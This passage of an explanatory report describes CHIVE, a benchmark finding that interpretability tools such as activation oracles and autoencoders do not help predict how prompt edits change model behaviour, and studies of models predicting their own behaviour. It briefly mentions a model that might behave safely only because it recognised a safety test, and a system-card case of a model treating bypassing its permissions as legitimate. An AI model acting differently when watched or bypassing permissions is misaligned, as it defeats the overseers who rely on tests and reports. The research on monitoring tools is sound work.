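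| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

*Results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.*

No tool improved any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls or showing more positions in the text did not help. An overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings for each tool did not help either. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target.

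The finding also held when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first. In that setting, CHIVE found natural counterparts to the hint tests. Asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. Moving the show from the start of the list to the end reduced this to 4 of 30 responses.

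### Descriptions without causes

The predictors did use the tools. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims but rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled.

In one misleading case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that word referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default did not matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

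The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link between them for only three (0.6 per cent) of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of these claims, but also for 30 per cent of the claims whose edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the predictor's estimate raised the AUC by only 0.001.

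The way developers train these autoencoders may be part of the reason. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) explain in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that one network turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Much of the descriptions' content summarised the preceding prompt, which a predictor in CHIVE could already read.

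Even a perfect description of a model's activations might not be enough to support causal claims. Suppose the predictors (*a*+*b*)/2 and max(*a*,*b*) each have an internal layer that records the two features. For a bird in nature, both layers hold (1,1) and both outputs are 1, so a correct description of the activations would be the same for both predictors. Yet changing the background alters only the output of (*a*+*b*)/2, because the predictors have different weights for turning the features into an output. Karvonen and colleagues raise the possibility that causal claims require access to a model's weights. They also allow that the information may be present in the activations and that better tools or instructions would extract it.

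### Implanted and natural behaviours

The null result was a surprise because the same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and then ask an auditor to find it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that its oracles matched or exceeded the best existing methods on several such tasks. In one type of game, the model has a secret word that it must not reveal, and a good strategy is to look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. This does not work for natural behaviours like Gemma's error, because their cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. Even in auditing games, *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an earlier finding that informative tool outputs do not necessarily help the auditing agent.

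CHIVE has limits as a test of the tools. The predictors could read the target model's activations but could not edit them or the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiment. Some outcomes may be unpredictable, which would limit how much the tools could improve predictions. The task also has no practical use in itself, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens.

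A co-author, commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online post about the results, calls the test fair but not the strongest case for interpretability. Interpretability tools may be more valuable where it is hard to edit the prompt cleanly. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it has recognised a safety test. To check this by editing the prompt, testers would need a scenario that looks real and still gives the model a chance to do serious harm. A reader of the post suggested that some of the behaviours might involve little internal processing to detect. For instance, if lists of shows in the training data usually start with the best one, a model could simply have learned to choose the first.

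Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. In one card, Anthropic concluded from a tool's output that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim. They advise treating such causal claims as no more than "suggestive evidence". Most of these case studies also don't compare the tool's output with what a careful reader could have inferred from the conversation.

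Another defence is that the tools suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but in these cases the hypothesis could be generated without an autoencoder.

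### Reading activations and changing them

No independent team appears to have repeated the CHIVE tool test, but two later studies are relevant to it. Bazzani and Mossing built a better autoencoder for Qwen3-8B that uses activations from several layers and from earlier positions in the text. They tested it on multiple-choice questions in which a black square had marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. Qwen3-8B answered wrongly in every test case. In half of the cases it would have answered correctly without the misleading mark, and in the other half it would have made the same mistake. A judge had to tell these two kinds of error apart from the autoencoder's description.

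The new autoencoder did better on most of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That fits the CHIVE result, but their descriptions came from a single position, the misleading mark. Activations may show the mark's influence more clearly later, when the model is about to answer. The study is also not fully independent of CHIVE, since Bazzani trained one of the autoencoders that CHIVE tested.

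Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, changed activations as well as reading them. They gave two small models accounts of moral disputes, with or without a remark from the user that the author of the account was in the wrong. To avoid the noise of sampling, they kept the response fixed and compared the probabilities that the model gave each successive word under the two prompts. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Then they ran the model on one prompt, replaced some of its activations with those from the other, and calculated how much of the gap this closed:

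$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL divergence after the replacement}}{\text{KL divergence before}}$$

Replacing activations at the final question and at "filler" such as line breaks closed 16 per cent of the gap in a Gemma 4 model and 19 per cent in a small DeepSeek model. Replacing the same number at random positions closed much less. Part of the remark's influence therefore passes through positions where a reader would see nothing relevant, even though the responses seldom mentioned the remark. Most of the influence has not been located. The method needs activations from both prompts, so the tester must already have chosen an edit and run the edited prompt. It can help show how a known cause works inside the model, but it does not predict whether an edit will matter.

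### Models that predict the effect of edits on themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They used about 37,000 such examples to train Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

On new claims, both trained models came within 0.03 of the AUC that Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same conversations. On the unfiltered claims, they slightly outperformed Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033, so Opus's score from reading the conversations is not an upper limit. The training also carried over to hints, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B said in every case that removing a user's opinion about a moral dispute would change its answer, whether or not this was true. Afterwards, it said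 so in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to an entirely new setting.

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. Or it may have learned how it tends to behave from training examples, as any other model could. To distinguish these, researchers train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first still predicts itself better, it probably has some privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training both on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama did.

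Earlier results conflict on whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. They found no such advantage for hints, but Li and colleagues did, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own. Success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

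Karvonen and colleagues can't explain why their result differs from Li's. One possibility they mention is that a model must learn its general habits before it can use any private information, and that this may take more training data for CHIVE's varied claims than for hints. They tested only two small models, and privileged access could emerge in larger ones.

Yes/no predictions are useful only when someone has already thought of the edit. The team therefore also trained the models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, each with experiments that would test it. Other models then used these explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones, which could already predict fairly well from the conversation, less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confidently worded about causes but often wrong.
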